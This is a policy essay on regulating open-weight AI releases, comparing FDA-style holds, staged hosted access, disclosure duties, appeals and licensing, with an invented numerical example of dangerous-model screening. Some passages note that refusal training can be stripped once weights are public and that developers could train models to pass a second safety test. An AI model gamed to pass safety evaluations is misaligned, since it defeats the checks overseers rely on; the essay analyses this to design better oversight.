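Fixing an open-weight model is harder than resolving a typical FDA hold. Those holds often concern familiar defects with standard remedies, such as testing another batch of the drug. Training a model to refuse, the usual fix for a hosted model, would not last once the weights were public. Removing dangerous material from the training data might work better. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which publishes the Inkling models, cites early research in which such filtering lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. But a capable model might infer the missing knowledge, and filtering would require the developer to retrain the model from scratch,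 which could take months.

A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists four grounds on which an agency might act. Three concern the quality of the review: a missing report, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, or too little time or access for a proper evaluation. A developer could probably fix any of these within weeks. The fourth is that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working, which may have no quick fix.

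Changes outside the model could also justify ending a hold. If the danger comes from a flaw in hospital software, the hold could end once most hospitals have installed the repair. Thinking Machines likewise expects some models that are too risky to publish now to become less risky as defences improve. The order would have to specify whose repairs count and who checks them, or the developer would be waiting on people it cannot influence.

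### Hosted access before weights

Phased drug trials work because the company can watch the first participants and stop the trial. A developer can do the same with a hosted model, but not with published weights. Phased exposure therefore transfers well to every step before publication but gives little protection at publication.

OpenAI used staged release in 2019, when it published successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. AIPGWG (2024), an AI policy working group, urged the US government to assess the risks of open models across the whole range from fully closed to fully open. NTIA, a telecommunications and information agency in the Commerce Department, has described an option in which the government would approve a model's licence terms before the developer releases the weights, or at other points in a staged release. Licence terms are a weak control, however. The Chinese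 military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Thinking Machines has published one of the more detailed schemes for staged release. A small group gets access to the model through an API, then the public gets monitored access, and the company may then release the weights if the evidence supports it. During this process, vetted defenders use the model to find and repair flaws, or fine-tune it into defensive tools, and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative stage, because it shows what people can do with a model they can retrain, while the company can still monitor them and revoke access.

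Seeing little misuse during hosted access is only weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, since a criminal who plans to remove the safeguards can wait for the download. Thinking Machines also has not yet said what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, though it promises a fuller framework. Without such rules, a developer could go through every stage in two weeks and publish the weights on the date it had originally planned.

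*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes an intermediate step for models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to science. Only vetted researchers could download them, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never qualify for open release.

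The comparison with Biobank understates the problem of leaks, because one leaked copy of the weights amounts to publication. If 200 laboratories each had a 1 percent chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 percent. Restricted downloads would therefore suit a handful of institutions better than a whole research field.

### A published finding and a duty to answer it

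Requiring a public reply to a published finding is the easiest feature to copy. The Transportation Department must answer accident investigators' recommendations within 90 days, and the public record of recommendations and replies remains useful for years because the same railways and airlines keep running. For open-weight models, a warning is most useful before the weights are published, when a download site can still decline to carry the model or a large customer can ask for changes. The law would therefore have to require that the finding and the developer's reply appear at least several days before the weights.

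A disclosure requirement would also have to set a minimum standard for the content of the published documents. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a cursory document. Anthropic's framework would have the outside evaluator publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

At present there is often little to publish. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper recommends, and most followed none.

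### What the developer must prove

The FDA and the NRC can fairly refuse an application for lack of proof because companies broadly know how much proof is enough. Nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability under all conditions, so a general duty to prove safety would let an AI regulator refuse any model. The developer would instead have to meet a defined test, such as showing that a skilled team with a stated budget cannot get the model to do any of a list of dangerous tasks, even by retraining it.

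Even that would be excessive for most releases. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. A threshold could limit the burden to models that might be dangerous. Anthropic proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It expects that a capability test may eventually make more sense, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

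The financial test is a poor fit for open weights, because a small laboratory that gives its model away can reach as many people as a rich one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's suggestion of lighter rules for small companies with few users has a similar weakness, because a developer with no customers may publish a model that millions of people then download.

### Who goes to court, and what a refusal settles

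The *Freedman* rule, which makes the censor go to court, protects people who cannot afford a lawsuit. It would work for open-weight models only if the developer had to wait for the judge's decision before releasing the weights.

Under one possible arrangement in Anthropic's framework, the agency would normally have to sue, but it could impose a provisional remedy if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The burden of action would stay on the government, and the weights would stay where they are. The word "imminent" would raise the same difficulty as in the FRONTIER Act.

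The NRC refused Oklo's reactor without prejudice, which left the company free to apply again. Developers of open-weight models should have the same right, but they would need a quick second review that reuses the evidence from the first, because an AI model may be out of date within a year, while a reactor design can still be valuable after five.

Repeated applications also give a dangerous model more chances to pass by luck. If a test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing one test and a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The reviewer must therefore count earlier failures unless the developer has changed the model.

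The right to appeal to an independent body discourages officials from punishing companies they dislike. Anthropic proposes allowing an expedited appeal to the courts and requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike. A court could ask a standing panel of experts for a quick opinion on the tests, as the FDA does with its advisory committees, and decide the legal questions itself. However, appeals would mostly correct wrongful refusals, because a developer has no reason to challenge a mistaken clearance and the people a model might harm may never hear of it.

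### Powers after publication

Post-market powers transfer worst, because nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring hosting sites such as Hugging Face to restrict or suspend models that prove harmful, which would at least slow their spread. Incident reporting would work badly because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, developers cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it.

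Promises of later research should count for little in the decision to publish a model. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study, even though they still had a regulator to please and other drugs to sell. A government that wants to know how a published model behaves should pay someone other than the developer to keep testing it, including the altered versions that people share. It should then use the results when it reviews the next model.

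### An invented example

In this invented example, developers want to publish 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones, or 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. Only 14 percent of the flagged models (16 out of 114) are therefore dangerous. Even though the test is fairly good, most flagged models are harmless because harmless models are so much more common.

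If flags are only advisory and developers ignore half of them, they release 12 dangerous models (8 that were flagged and 4 that the test missed) and withhold 49 harmless ones. Barring release after a single flag reduces the dangerous releases to the 4 that the test missed, but withholds all 98 flagged harmless models.

Now suppose that a flagged model is held and then released if it passes a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and independent of the first, it wrongly clears 3.2 of the 16 dangerous models, bringing the total number of dangerous models released to 7.2. It also clears 88.2 of the flagged harmless models after a delay, leaving only 9.8 withheld. A model that both tests flag is dangerous 57 percent of the time (12.8 out of 22.6), which is a much better basis for a lasting refusal.

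| Rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models withheld | Harmless models delayed by a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, ignored half the time | 12 | 49 | 0 |
| Bar after one flag | 4 | 98 | 0 |
| Hold, with an independent second test | 7.2 | 9.8 | 88.2 |
| Hold, but half of the second results copy the first | 5.6 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Hold, but developers learn to pass the second test | 13.6 | 9.8 | 88.2 |
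| Bar after one flag, for the 100 most capable models only | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Two clean tests required of every model | 0.8 | 186.2 | 793.8 |

The hold's accuracy depends heavily on the second test being independent of the first. If both evaluators use similar questions, so that half of the second results repeat the first, the hold withholds 53.9 harmless models, and only 21 percent of the models flagged twice are dangerous. If all of the second results repeated the first, the hold would withhold the same models as the bar but take longer.

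Developers could also train their models to pass the second test. If it then caught only 40 percent of the flagged dangerous models, developers would release 13.6 dangerous models under the hold, more than under advice that they ignore half the time. The second evaluator should therefore use different methods, and the developer should not choose the evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

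A good threshold for review might help as much as a second test. If 18 of the 20 dangerous models were among the 100 most capable, prohibitive review of only those 100 would allow the release of 5.6 dangerous models, including 2 never examined, and block 8.2 harmless ones. Of the models flagged, 64 percent would be dangerous. Real thresholds may be less accurate, especially if they rely on computing power alone.

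The best rule also depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. If delaying a harmless model does a tenth as much harm as withholding it permanently, the hold with an independent second test is better than the advisory rule no matter how harmful the dangerous models are. Under the same assumption, the bar is better than the hold only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 25 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. That could easily be true of a model that helps someone start an epidemic, but perhaps not of one that writes slightly better scam emails.

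The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough. If that harm is around 1,000 times the harm from a wrongful refusal, it implies that nothing should be published. Carpenter and Ezell say that anyone considering a worst-case scenario should also consider how people would respond to it. Hospitals can repair software and governments can stockpile protective equipment, so the harm from a release is partly under their control.

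### Four ways to combine the features

The strongest reason to rely on advice alone is that the tests are poor. If six out of seven flags are false, a government that blocks flagged models will mostly block useful ones. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open models give people more control over the technology they depend on. Advisory review also gives officials less power that they could abuse. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

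Advisory review can also be a first step toward stricter rules. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, supports the bill partly because developers' disclosures would help Congress design permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Modest rules are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice had become law.

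But OpenAI's blueprint relies on disclosure before a release and liability after it, and neither can retrieve the weights. Under the advisory rule in the example, developers release 12 dangerous models. A second test would not help much, because developers who ignored half of the repeated warnings would release 13.6.

A short hold that lapses automatically would suit a government that wants time but fears it would misuse a veto. An adverse finding would stop publication for perhaps 30 days, during which a second evaluator would test the model and software makers would repair whatever flaws the model had found. The developer could then publish unless the government took further action. A mistaken hold would delay publication by only a month, and a hostile official could not keep a model off the internet indefinitely without persuading someone else. The weakness is that a month is too short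 to prepare for some dangers, such as a new pathogen, though it may be enough to repair a browser.

There is a case for a temporary hold on release that becomes a bar when the potential harm is severe, because it would reserve the strongest power for cases where the evidence is better and a mistake would be worst. Developers could release most flagged models after a clean second test or when the hold ended. The bar would apply only if an independent second test confirmed the danger and the harm could be catastrophic. It would last until the developer fixed the defect or showed that circumstances had changed.

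Several proposals contain parts of this design. Özcan and colleagues would allow more openness as a developer demonstrates more safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for clear thresholds for open release, stronger safeguards and better preparation for misuse. One option in Anthropic's framework is to ban a developer from deploying further models until it corrects its violations. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei told Axios that he wants mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

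None of them yet specifies how severe the harm must be or how sure the reviewer must be. Those definitions would determine the outcome of most hard cases, and companies would fight over them. The government would also need two sets of evaluators who work differently, and the field barely has one set now.

Under full licensing, an agency could demand more evidence before approving any model, even if nobody had raised a concern about it, and developers would have a reason to produce that evidence. In the example, barring models after a single flag would still allow the release of 4 dangerous models that the test never flags. Requiring two clean tests would cut that number to 0.8. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours an approval gate partly because it would put the burden of proof on developers before their models spread into thousands of other products.

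Licensing would also withhold 186.2 harmless models in the example and make every other developer wait for a second test. It would be better than a bar after one flag only if a dangerous release did at least 28 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and the ratio would have to be higher once the delays are counted. An agency could withhold and delay fewer models by requiring licenses only for the most capable ones, which would make the regime much more like a hold that can become a bar. The main difference would then be what happens when the agency makes no decision.
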